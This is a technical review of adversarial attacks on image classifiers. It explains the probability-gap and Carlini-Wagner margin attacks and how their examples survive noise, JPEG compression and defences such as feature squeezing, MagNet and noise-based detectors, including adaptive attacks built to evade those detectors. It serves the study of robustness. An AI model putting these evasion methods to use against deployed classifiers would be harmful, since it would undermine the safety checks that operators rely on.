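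On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the median box contained about $10^{573}$ images and took around two minutes to find. The count is so large largely because each image has 3,072 pixel values. Spread evenly, it allows only about 1.5 choices per value. For geometric changes, the method searches over angles and scales instead of pixels. In one set of regions, covering rotation, scaling and shearing, the median region contained at least $10^{599}$ images, and each region took about twenty minutes to find.

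Dimitrov and colleagues also tested the boxes against randomised smoothing. They took the image at the centre of each box, moved it back within the allowed L2 distance of the original if necessary, and measured the radius within which the smoothed classifier kept the wrong label. This radius was on average two to six times that of the individual attacks used to build the box. Larger perturbations do not explain the gain, because the same distance limit applied to both. The ratio falls to between 1.6 and 2.7 when the comparison uses the 95th percentile of the individual attacks. The comparison also favours PARADE somewhat, since the researchers picked the noise level that gave its examples the largest radius and used that level for all the examples.

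They also built 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits using expectation over transformation, which gives no guarantee for transformations it did not sample. The average success rate in these regions was 95.5%. They then sampled from the corner of each region nearest to the unaltered image, taking one tenth of the region's length in each dimension. The success rate was below 50% in 14 of the 24 corners, and zero in nine of them. With three dimensions, such a corner is a thousandth of the region's volume, so random processing would seldom land there, but a defender who can choose the transformation could aim for it. PARADE's regions have no such corners, but the verifiers it relies on do not yet scale to networks for ImageNet.

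## An attack that maximises the probability gap

Luo and colleagues designed their attack for someone who does not know how an image will be processed before it reaches the classifier. They argue that compression, resizing and smoothing vary too much to model in advance, so the attacker should make the target class's probability exceed every other class's by as much as possible. The image is then more likely to be classified as the target even if processing narrows the gap. Their attack maximises this probability gap within a limit on visible change and does not simulate the processing.

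### A distance that discounts busy regions

People notice a speck on a plain surface more easily than the same speck on a cluttered desk, an effect that vision researchers call contrast masking. To take account of it, Luo and colleagues compute the standard deviation (SD) of the 3-by-3 block around each pixel $x_i$ and divide the pixel's change $\delta_i$ by it:

$$D(X^*, X) = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\mathrm{SD}(x_i)}.$$

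The printed distance formula omits the absolute value of $\delta_i$, which would let a darkened pixel cancel out a brightened one. With intensities between 0 and 1, changing a pixel by 0.01 adds 0.5 to the distance where the standard deviation is 0.02, but only 0.05 where it is 0.2.

In a perfectly flat region the SD is zero, so any change there would make the distance infinite. Much of the background in an MNIST digit is flat, yet the paper reports finite distances even for an attack that alters the whole image. The code presumably used a minimum SD that the paper does not mention.

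*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) adapts the measure to tables of numbers, where a feature that varies little is treated like a smooth region of an image. In *GreedyFool*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider the measure incomplete because visibility also depends on background brightness and on which colour channel changes. They asked 60 people to score CIFAR-10 images on how visibly altered they looked. Their attack, which accounts for those factors, scored better than Luo and colleagues' in all ten classes.

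### Smoothing the runner-up

The attack looks for the image with the largest $P_t - \max_{i \neq t} P_i$ whose distance stays within a limit $D_{\max}$. The maximum has no well-defined gradient where two competitors tie, so Luo and colleagues replace it with a log-sum-exp of the probabilities:

$$\max_{i \neq t} P_i \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k} \log \sum_{i \neq t} e^{k P_i}.$$

For two competing classes with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.84 when $k = 1$ and 0.2000005 when $k = 100$, so an accurate value requires a large $k$.

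The constant $k$ also determines which classes the attack pushes down. The gradient of the smoothed maximum is a weighted average of the competitors' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{kP_i}$. If an image has probability 0.6 for ship (the target), 0.34 for dog and the remaining 0.06 spread evenly over eight other classes, dog gets about 15% of the weight when $k = 1$, 78% when $k = 10$ and practically all of it when $k = 100$.

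As $k$ approaches zero, all the weights approach $1/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The competitors' probabilities add up to $1 - P_t$, so the gradient of the smoothed gap becomes

$$\nabla P_t + \frac{1}{K-1}\nabla P_t = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\nabla P_t.$$

This points in the same direction as the gradient of the target probability alone. With a small $k$, the attack is therefore almost the same as the kind Luo and colleagues wanted to improve on. They do not report the value of $k$ they used in their experiments, and 100 appears only in the numerical illustration.

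### Choosing which pixels to change

The attack gives each pixel a "perturbation priority" by multiplying the gradient of the smoothed gap with respect to that pixel by the pixel's SD. This estimates how much the gap grows per unit of distance. Suppose one pixel in a smooth region has a gradient of 0.5 and an SD of 0.02, and another in a busy region has a gradient of 0.1 and an SD of 0.2. Their priorities are 0.01 and 0.02, so the attack ranks the second pixel higher even though changing it by the same amount has a fifth of the effect on the gap.

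Testing every possible group of pixels would take far too long, so the attack picks them greedily:

1. Compute the priority of every pixel in the current image.
2. Sort the pixels by priority and select the top $m$.
3. Change each selected pixel by a small amount $\delta$.
4. Recompute the distance from the original image. If it is still below $D_{\max}$, return to step 1.

Luo and colleagues used $m = 20$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If every SD were 0.1, each round would add 2 to the distance, and a limit of 70 would allow 35 rounds. The attack uses the gradient only to rank the pixels, not to set the step size, so the tiny gradients that hampered the probability gap in Carlini and Wagner's comparison do less harm here.

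The published algorithm does not specify whether to brighten or darken a pixel. Sorting by signed priority, largest first, favours pixels where brightening helps and puts those where darkening would help most last. Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues later modified the algorithm in *CapsAttacks* (2019) to choose whether to brighten or darken.

The loop also keeps widening the gap after the classifier outputs the target, and stops only when it has used up the allowed distance.

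### Two images of a ship

Luo and colleagues illustrate the argument with two adversarial versions of one photograph. The classifier labels both versions "ship" with a probability of 0.6, with "dog" as the runner-up. They compressed each version as a JPEG at quality 60.

| | Ship, before | Dog, before | Ship, after | Dog, after | Logit margin, before | Logit margin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
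| First version | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.61 | 0.58 |
| Second version | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.37 |

The first version survives compression, but the second is classified as a dog. Compression reduced their logit margins, which follow from the ratios of the probabilities, by nearly equal amounts, 0.94 for the first and 1.03 for the second. The first survived because it started with a larger margin. The probability gaps make compression seem to have hurt the second version more, since its gap fell by 0.42 and the first version's fell by 0.26.

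The example fits the argument well, and it fits the logit margin even better than the probability gap that the attack maximises. But it involves only two images, and Luo and colleagues do not report how they made them or how large the perturbations were.

### Survival on CIFAR-10

For the main experiment, they trained an eight-layer network with four convolutional layers, which classified 84.21% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They compared their attack with three others at a maximum distance of 70, a level they judged unlikely to attract much attention. The first was an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The second was L-BFGS, the optimisation attack that Szegedy's group introduced in 2013. The third was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which changes a few pixels by large amounts.

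The table shows the survival rate after adding Gaussian noise.

| Standard deviation of noise | Gap attack | JSMA | L-BFGS | Iterative FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98.5% | 98.25% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.10 | 94.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% |
| 0.15 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| 0.20 | 68.5% | 55.12% | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| 0.25 | 62.0% | 33.2% | 28.6% | 21.5% |

At the weakest noise the gap attack and JSMA were nearly tied, but at the strongest the gap attack led by almost 29 points. After JPEG compression, 76% of the gap attack's examples survived, compared with 52.3% for iterative FGSM. The gap attack also did best after blurring and after changes in contrast and brightness. Luo and colleagues report that results on MNIST were similar but give no figures.

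The strongest noise is much heavier than incidental processing would add, with a typical L2 length of almost 14 on a CIFAR-10 image before values are trimmed to the valid range. In a linear classifier with two classes, noise that is as likely to help as to hurt cannot reduce survival below 50%, but all three baselines fall well below that. Some of the loss must therefore come from competition among the ten classes or from the network's curvature. If heavy noise pushes most images towards one or two labels, an example's survival would also depend on whether its target is one of them. Testing unaltered images under the same noise would have revealed such a bias, but the paper does not include this test.

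### Other differences between the attacks

The objective is only one of several differences between the four attacks.

| Attack | What it tries to raise or lower | How it changes pixels | Distance it was designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | Target's lead over the runner-up | 20 per round, in small steps | Weighted by local SD |
| JSMA | Target up, total of all other classes down | Two at a time, in large steps | L0 |
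| L-BFGS | Target's cross-entropy | All together, by varying amounts | L2 |
| Iterative FGSM | Cross-entropy | All together, in equal steps | L∞ |

The common limit of 70 uses the gap attack's own distance measure, which none of the baselines is designed to keep small. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues recorded the average distance at which each attack first reached its target: 51.98 for the gap attack, 69.12 for L-BFGS, 78.23 for iterative FGSM and 92.25 for JSMA. On a typical image, the gap attack can therefore enlarge its perturbation by about 35% after succeeding, while L-BFGS can enlarge its perturbation by only about 1%. In the linear model from the previous section, a perturbation 1.35 times the shortest successful one survives any filter that keeps more than 74% of its effect, but at 1.01 times the filter has to keep about 99%.

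Those averages may belong to the other dataset, because the MNIST distances are larger in the paper's discussion but smaller in its figures. If the labels were swapped, the CIFAR-10 averages would be 44.78, 58.23, 65.23 and 80.34, in the same order, and the gap attack would still have the most room to spare.

Going by the reported averages, iterative FGSM and JSMA need more than the limit of 70 to succeed on a typical image. Their successes within the limit may therefore be mostly on easy images, which could raise their survival rates. Luo and colleagues do not report how often each attack succeeded before processing, so the size of this opposite bias is unknown.

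Perturbations at the same distance can also have very different L2 lengths. Suppose half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values have an SD of 0.02 and the other half 0.2. Changing all of them equally up to a distance of 70 gives an L2 length of about 0.05. Changing only the half with the higher SD, up to the same distance, gives 0.36, almost eight times as much. Size alone can affect whether a perturbation survives, since *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often undid small FGSM perturbations but failed on large ones.

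The stopping rules may differ too. JSMA as originally published stops as soon as the classifier outputs the target class, and Luo and colleagues refer readers to the original papers for the baselines' settings. If they kept that rule, they compared an attack that stops just past the decision boundary with one that continues to the limit.

JSMA came second, although it needed the greatest distance to succeed. Luo and colleagues suggest that a few large changes withstand noise better than many small ones. In a linear classifier, this would not be true of independent noise, which disturbs the margin by the same amount whatever the shape of the perturbation, though the shape can matter directly for blur and compression. JSMA may also have done well because it overshoots the decision boundary. Its original version changes two pixels by the full intensity range at each step, so the last step can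 move the image well past the boundary.

Iterative FGSM also poorly represents attacks that change every pixel. Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step examples survived best under blur, noise, JPEG compression and changes of contrast and brightness, and iterative least-likely-class examples survived worst, as in their photograph experiment. The step rule alone can therefore greatly affect whether an adversarial example survives.

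### The missing comparison

A direct test would run the same greedy loop twice, once with the gradient of the gap and once with that of the target probability, keeping the distance limit, step size and number of pixels the same. Luo and colleagues don't report this comparison, though it would have been easy to add, since letting $k$ approach zero in their formula produces the target-probability version. Without it, their results show that the complete attack makes durable examples, but not how much of the durability comes from lowering the runner-up's probability.

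Their claim that earlier attacks "only maximize the probability of the target class" is also too broad. Carlini and Wagner had tried the probability gap in 2016 and adopted the logit margin. Luo and colleagues neither cite that attack nor use it as a baseline. JSMA is a less clear exception. It selects pixels that raise the target's output and lower the total of the others. With softmax outputs, these two requirements are the same because probabilities sum to one. They differ only if the attack uses logits, and even then JSMA does not single out the runner-up.

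The attack in *GreedyFool* is close to the missing version of the gap attack because it has no term for the runner-up. It ranks candidate changes by how much they raise the target's probability per unit of visible change. But it also uses a different distance measure and an evolutionary search instead of gradients, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared the two attacks only on how visible their changes are.

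### Later versions of the gap attack

Marchisio and colleagues applied their version of the attack to networks that recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The attack uses only the output probabilities, and finds each pixel's effect by slightly raising and lowering its value. A capsule network, a design meant to preserve the spatial arrangement of an object's parts, gave the correct label for a 120 km/h sign a probability of 0.037, with "double curve" next at 0.030. After 13 rounds of the attack, "double curve" was ahead with a probability of 0.034. A conventional nine-layer network gave the correct label a probability of 0.976, and fooling it took nine rounds and a more visible perturbation.

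In this example, the gaps on the capsule network were only a few thousandths, but its probabilities also moved less than the conventional network's when the pixels changed. A small gap on the capsule network is therefore not necessarily more fragile than a larger one on the conventional network. Marchisio and colleagues repeat the claim that a larger gap makes an example more robust to compression and resizing, but they did not compress or resize any of their adversarial images to check.

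*Is Spiking Secure?* (2019) uses almost the same algorithm to make a handwritten "five" look like a "three" to a conventional network. After 14 rounds, "three" had a probability of 55.74% and "five" 44.16%, at a distance of 20.18. One more round raised the distance by 8%, to 21.77, and more than doubled the gap, from 0.12 to 0.27. The gap widened because the attack continued after it first succeeded. Maximising the probability of "three" would have ranked the pixels in almost the same order as maximising the gap, because the two classes had 99.9% of the probability.

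The same paper attacks a spiking network, which converts pixel intensities into random pulses. In one run the attack succeeded at round 9, when the target class, "three", had 50.6% and "eight", which was neither the original class nor the target, had 49.4%. "Five" was ahead again in later rounds. The random pulses may explain why the success did not last, but the gap at round 9 was also only 0.012, even though the objective pushes down the strongest competing class.

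## The confidence setting against fixed filters and detectors

The gap attack widens the target's lead until it runs out of allowed distance. Carlini and Wagner instead let the attacker choose the lead in advance. Their attack looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max(-m,\; -\kappa),$$

where $m$ is the logit margin of the altered image, $c$ is a weight and $\kappa$ is the confidence setting. While $m$ is below $\kappa$, the second term equals $-m$, so the search gains by raising the margin. Once $m$ reaches $\kappa$, the second term stops changing and only the distance term matters, so the search shrinks the perturbation until the margin is back at $\kappa$. If $c$ is large enough, the attack ends at the closest image it can find with a margin of $\kappa$.

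Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 in their main experiments, which leaves the target class and the runner-up almost tied. They raised it only to make examples that also fool other networks. In their later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), they called examples made with $\kappa = 0$ low-confidence and those made with larger values high-confidence.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

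An attack computes pixel intensities as fractions, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding moves each value by up to half a level. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, rounding typically produces an L2 distance of about 0.06, nearly a fifth of the average 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed for a random target.

In a linear classifier, such errors change the label of an example exactly on the boundary half the time. A very small margin almost always prevents this. In the earlier linear model, whose gradient has length 2.77, a $\kappa$ of 0.01 would preserve the label more than 99.9% of the time.

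Rounding can do more damage on ImageNet, where the untargeted attack needed an average L2 distance of only 0.32 across 268,203 values. If spread evenly, this change would be about a sixth of an intensity level per value, and rounding would restore the original image. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the image first and, if the attack no longer works, adjust one pixel value at a time until it does. This repair never failed, and all their success rates are for rounded images. They note that rounding was mostly not a problem for earlier attacks because those attacks changed pixels by much more, for example by 10% of the full range.

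### How feature squeezing works

Feature squeezing turns this fragility into a defence by simplifying the image far more than rounding does. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, describe a detector that works as follows:

1. Make simplified copies of the image. One copy has fewer intensity levels. To reduce a value to $i$ bits, the detector multiplies it by $2^i - 1$, rounds it and divides by $2^i - 1$ again, so at one bit every pixel becomes black or white. Another copy goes through a 2-by-2 median filter. For colour images, a third copy averages similar patches from a wider area.
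2. Run the classifier on the original and on each copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. This gives a score between 0 and 2.
4. Reject the image if the largest score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets so that at most 5% of legitimate images exceed it.

Xu and colleagues advise against classifying the squeezed copy without the comparison. An attacker could make an image that looks uniformly grey by setting every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, and the one-bit filter would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

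Squeezing alone nevertheless did well in an early test with static attackers. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran Carlini and Wagner's L0, L2 and L∞ attacks, with nearly all settings at their defaults, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 2-by-2 median filter cut targeted success from nearly 100% to between 1.1% and 5.7%, but it restored the correct label less often than it blocked the target label. On CIFAR-10, 67.2% of the filtered L2 examples received the correct label, 3.3% the target label, and almost 30% some other wrong label. The filter itself caused some of these errors, since it lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.3% to 73.0%. Xu and colleagues point out that these attacks are vulnerable to squeezing partly because they change the image as little as possible.

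### Raising the confidence setting

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested whether attacks with a larger $\kappa$ would get past the full detector. They started at 10, the value they say the original tests used, and attacked 100 images from each dataset without using knowledge of the squeezers. The table shows how often Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fooled the classifier undetected.

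| Dataset | κ | Success, untargeted | Mean L2 | Success, least likely class | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0% | 3.21 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 24% | 3.98 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 91% | 4.81 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 100% | 5.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 6% | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 2.13 |
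| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 4.96 |

The steady rise in success fits the earlier filter model, whose threshold in $\kappa$ varies from image to image.

The detector's thresholds help explain why a margin of 10 achieved nothing on MNIST. Suppose the target has a probability close to 1 in the unsqueezed image and $p$ in the squeezed copy. The score is then $2(1-p)$. The MNIST threshold is 0.0029, so $p$ must stay above 0.9985, which requires log-odds of at least 6.5 after squeezing. An example can therefore keep its label with high probability and still be detected. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.14, so $p$ only has to stay above 0.43, and an example could escape detection even if the target is no longer the most likely class in the squeezed copy.

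The CIFAR-10 threshold also lets through adversarial examples with very low margins. If the target and the true class each have a probability of 0.5, and squeezing returns all the probability to the true class, the score is only 1, which is below the threshold, so the detector accepts the image. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce confident errors because a defender could easily reject unconfident ones. If the defender doesn't reject unconfident predictions, evasion on CIFAR-10 might first fall and then rise as $\kappa$ increases, but Sharma and Chen's lowest setting is too high to show whether it does.

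A larger margin requires a larger perturbation. On MNIST, each additional unit of $\kappa$ added between 0.05 and 0.06 to the untargeted L2 distance, a nearly constant rate, as in a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, the increase per unit rose from 0.02 between $\kappa = 10$ and $\kappa = 30$ to 0.07 between $\kappa = 50$ and $\kappa = 70$, and the total distance grew about tenfold. At $\kappa = 70$, the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.24, almost a quarter of the full range and about eight times the common limit of 8/255, although Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal.

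### The same success without a margin target

Distortion rose with $\kappa$ throughout, so these results do not separate the effect of a larger margin from that of a larger perturbation. Sharma and Chen also ran the iterative fast gradient sign method, which follows the training loss and has no margin setting, so they raised its L∞ budget instead. On CIFAR-10, it reached 100% untargeted success at an L2 distance of 1.83, while the margin attack reached 96% at 1.42 and 100% at 2.83.

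The margin objective looks better when the attacks are targeted. With $\kappa = 50$ and the least likely class as the target, the margin attack succeeded on 94% of images at an L2 distance of 2.13, while the gradient sign method reached 100% at 5.04. But Sharma and Chen report the gradient sign method only at the budget where its success peaked, so it may have done nearly as well at a much smaller budget.

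On MNIST, the gradient sign method needed an L∞ budget of 0.9 to reach 100% untargeted success, which visibly ruined the digits. This is largely because the one-bit filter restores any pure black or white pixel that has moved by less than 0.5. An attack that spreads equal changes over the whole image therefore has no effect on those pixels until each change is at least 0.5. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack can instead make large changes to the pixels that matter.

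The shape of the perturbation also matters when the objective stays the same. A third attack, the elastic-net attack (EAD), uses the same margin objective and the same $\kappa$ but adds a penalty on the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels. On MNIST, EAD with $\kappa = 20$ succeeded on 80% of images at an L2 distance of 2.77. The ordinary attack with $\kappa = 30$ succeeded on only 64%, even though it used a larger margin and a larger L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks did equally well at $\kappa = 30$ in two of the three tests, and the ordinary attack did slightly better in all three at $\kappa = 50$, although Sharma and Chen state that EAD did better in all cases.

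One comparison in the original evaluation of feature squeezing is even harder to reconcile with a simple benefit from the margin objective. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues ran the iterative gradient sign method at an average L2 distance of 0.37 and Carlini and Wagner's attack, targeting the least likely class, at 0.36. The detector caught 55% of the successful gradient sign examples and all of the successful Carlini and Wagner examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that the gradient sign examples escape because their perturbations are larger, but here the average lengths are almost equal. The choice of target is a more likely reason. The gradient sign attack was untargeted, so it could move toward whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, and may have gone further past the boundary with a perturbation of the same length.

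### Optimising against the squeezers

Besides fooling individual squeezers, as described earlier, He et al. attacked the combined detector. Their attack runs two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on the smoothed image, and follows the gradients of both. Bit-depth reduction has no useful gradient, so the attack leaves it out of the search. Instead, it restarts several times from random points and keeps only images whose full detection score is below 0.3076.

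The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10 the average L2 distance was 0.60, and the average detection score was 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for unaltered images. The static attack in Sharma and Chen's experiment needed a distance of 1.42 for 96% success, even though its detector had a more lenient threshold. The classifiers and squeezers also differed, so the ratio between the two distances only roughly indicates how much knowing the defence helps an attacker.

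On MNIST, knowing the defence helped the attacker less. Xu and colleagues re-ran He and colleagues' attack on a different classifier with a much stricter threshold of 0.0029, and added targeted versions. Sharma and Chen used the same pre-trained classifier and thresholds for their static attack, so the two sets of results are fairly comparable.

| Attack on the MNIST detector | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
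|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the detector | 68% (L2 2.80) | 44% (L2 4.14) | 24% (L2 4.67) |
| Static, κ = 30 | 64% (L2 3.02) | 67% (L2 3.97) | 91% (L2 4.81) |

"Next class" means the following digit. The static attack did far better on both kinds of target at similar distances. Each figure comes from about 100 images, and the two teams may have averaged the distances over different sets of examples, but a gap of 24% to 91% is too wide to be explained by sampling error. The tailored attack had no gradient for the one-bit filter and depended on lucky restarts to get past it. A large margin gave the static attack some protection against a filter it did not account for. This is the best evidence in these experiments for setting a high $\kappa$ when an attacker cannot optimise through the processing.

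Xu and colleagues object that both kinds of success need unrealistically visible changes. When they limited the tailored attack to an L∞ budget of 0.3, its success fell to 1% untargeted and 0% for both targets. Picking the one-bit filter's cut-off at random, instead of always using 0.5, reduced the unlimited attack's success from 68% untargeted and 44% and 24% for the two targets to about 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who optimised against three possible cut-offs at once raised these rates to about 47%, 35% and 29%, but needed even larger perturbations.

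### MagNet and the cost of going too far

Feature squeezing mostly became easier to evade as $\kappa$ rose. MagNet, another defence from 2017, became easier to evade only up to a certain $\kappa$. It uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They are trained on ordinary images so that they reconstruct unusual ones poorly. A detector rejects images with a large reconstruction error. The classifier then labels the reconstructions of the remaining images, because reconstruction should remove small perturbations. In *MagNet* (2017), the defence correctly handled more than 99% of adversarial MNIST digits at every $\kappa$ from 0 to 40, although the attack almost always succeeded against the undefended classifier.

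Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, could not reproduce results that good when they trained MagNet themselves. They tested Carlini and Wagner's attack with $\kappa$ up to 40 on MNIST and up to 100 on CIFAR-10. Their version was weakest at $\kappa = 15$ on MNIST, where 10% of examples got through, and at $\kappa = 20$ on CIFAR-10, where 52% did. Low-margin examples fail because reconstruction removes the perturbation. Higher-margin examples withstand reconstruction but need perturbations that the detector flags. On MNIST, with $\kappa$ between about 10 and 20, reconstruction was already becoming less effective and the detector was not yet catching many examples.

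The shape of the perturbation again made a large difference. With $\kappa$ at 15 for both attacks, EAD got 90% of its MNIST examples through, compared with 10% for the ordinary attack. Adding two detectors that compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction reduced EAD's best result to 56%. We can't tell from the reported distortions whether EAD used larger perturbations, because they include impossible pairs, such as an L1 distance of 0.27 with an L2 distance of 2.73, when L1 can never be smaller than L2.

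Carlini and Wagner used an adaptive attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), assuming that the attacker knows the defender uses MagNet but does not know the parameters of its autoencoders. Lu and colleagues present EAD as a way to break MagNet without knowing that the defender uses it.

### JPEG against minimal and larger perturbations

JPEG compression has no detector to flag a large perturbation, so it should be a cleaner test of the margin. However, the main JPEG studies varied the size of the perturbation and left $\kappa$ at 0. *Shield* (2018), which proposes JPEG compression as a defence for ImageNet classifiers, gives the following accuracies for a ResNet-50 under static attacks, with a budget of 4 intensity levels for the gradient sign attacks.

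| Attack | Size (L2, normalised) | No compression | Quality 90 | Quality 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.59% | 74.83% | 67.72% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.0025 | 10.29% | 74.43% | 67.32% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.0533 | 7.49% | 55.18% | 62.43% |
| Single-step gradient sign | 0.0597 | 18.40% | 45.12% | 55.81% |

After compression at quality 90, the Carlini-Wagner examples lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.4 points compared with clean images compressed the same way, while the iterative gradient sign examples lowered it by almost 20 points. But the gradient sign perturbations were more than 20 times as large, and the Carlini-Wagner examples had no margin beyond what misclassification required, so this difference doesn't show that a margin objective produces fragile examples.

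Even the lightest compression can undo minimal perturbations. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, attack success fell most steeply between uncompressed images and JPEG at quality 100, which discards almost nothing. One of the attacks tested, DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The result is therefore little evidence of how well JPEG would work against an attacker who aimed for a margin.

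*Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) also used Carlini and Wagner's attack with $\kappa = 0$, but strengthened the finished perturbation by multiplying it by a constant. In a linear classifier, this is equivalent to raising $\kappa$, because the best direction is the same at every length. In a real network, an attack with a higher $\kappa$ can choose a new direction at each length, while scaling keeps the direction that was best for a tiny perturbation. *Shield* avoided scaling on the grounds that it violates the attack's optimisation criterion. Raising $\kappa$ would have strengthened the attack without violating that criterion.

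### Four attacks that see only scores

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that tried to make a ResNet-152 label cats as dogs using only the model's confidence scores. Each attack had 150 images and an L∞ budget of 0.1. An example counted as surviving JPEG compression if the target class's probability dropped by less than 0.05.

By that measure, 15.33% of the examples from Square Attack survived, compared with 2.00% for SimBA, which changes the image in one direction at a time, such as a single pixel. The rate was 1.33% for a version of SimBA that changes frequencies instead of pixels. Two differences could explain Square Attack's higher rate. It uses the logit margin by default in untargeted runs, and it adds large squares to the image. Compression preserves coarse patterns like these better than isolated pixels.

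The researchers' own attack, ECLIPSE, had the best result, at 18.67%, and has no margin term. It makes small changes that raise the target's probability, blurs its gradient estimate before each update and stops once the target's probability exceeds 0.5. It beat Square Attack by only five images, but the median drop in target probability was 0.15 for ECLIPSE and 0.50 for the other three attacks. Panebianco and colleagues credit the resilience of ECLIPSE and Square Attack to their coarser perturbations, which agrees with the example of fine and coarse patterns in the filter model.

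Their experiment measures how stable the target's probability was, not the survival rate defined at the start. A drop of 0.10 counts as a failure even if the classifier still outputs "dog", which penalises an attack that starts with a large lead. An ECLIPSE example whose target probability falls from just above 0.50 to 0.35 may or may not keep its label, so the results don't show how many examples still worked.

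### When too much stability looks suspicious

MagNet penalises a high $\kappa$ indirectly, through the size of the perturbation. Two detectors from 2019 measure how the prediction changes when the defender disturbs the image. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann add random noise and measure how the differences between logits shift. They flag an image if the shift is unusual for the predicted class.

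*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, by Hu and colleagues, combines two tests. An ordinary image should keep its label under random noise, but a few steps of a gradient attack should be enough to change it. An adversarial example just over the decision boundary is likely to fail the noise test. One with a very large margin passes the noise test but may fail the other because changing its label takes too many steps. An attacker facing this detector therefore has to aim for a margin within a range instead of raising $\kappa$ as far as possible.

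Carlini and Wagner had already described the general way to defeat such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*: the attacker writes a new objective that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector together. They defeated all ten detection methods they examined this way, and found that the obvious choice of objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry used the same approach to break both of the 2019 detectors in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Against the noise test of Roth and colleagues, they adjusted the image until its logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. Because that objective sets a value for every logit, the target's lead ends up the same size as on a normal image.

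## Building random transformations into the attack

An attacker who knows how a defence picks its transformations, or can guess how a camera will distort an image, can average its objective over sampled transformations during the search instead of relying on a wide margin to survive them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, expectation over transformation (EOT), to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints.

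### Averaging over sampled transformations

Let $\tau$ be a transformation drawn at random from a distribution that the attacker chooses. The attack looks for the image $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\log P_t(\tau(x')) - \lambda\, d(\tau(x'), \tau(x))\big],$$

where $P_t$ is the target's probability, $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. Athalye and colleagues measure the distance after the transformation, because that is the image the classifier receives, and in a colour space where equal distances look about equally different to people. The search runs as follows:

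1. Draw a batch of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and added noise.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute the objective for the result.
3. Carry each gradient back through the classifier and the transformation to the original pixels, and average the gradients.
4. Update the image, trim it to the valid range and return to step 1 with new draws.

Sampling works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses this fact to attack randomised defences. For a solid object, the attack changes the surface colours. In any one pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of these colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

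The objective is the target's log-probability, with no term for the runner-up, but its average still bounds how often the attack can fail. The cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ on any draw that fails, so if it averages $\bar L$ over all draws, at most a fraction $\bar L / \log 2$ of them fail. For example, an average of 0.05 guarantees that the model predicts the target label on at least 92.8% of the draws.

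### A turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target classes. The transformations combined rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and Gaussian noise. Over 1,000 new random transformations of each adversarial image, the classifier returned the target label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time. Under the same kinds of transformations, it labeled the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time.

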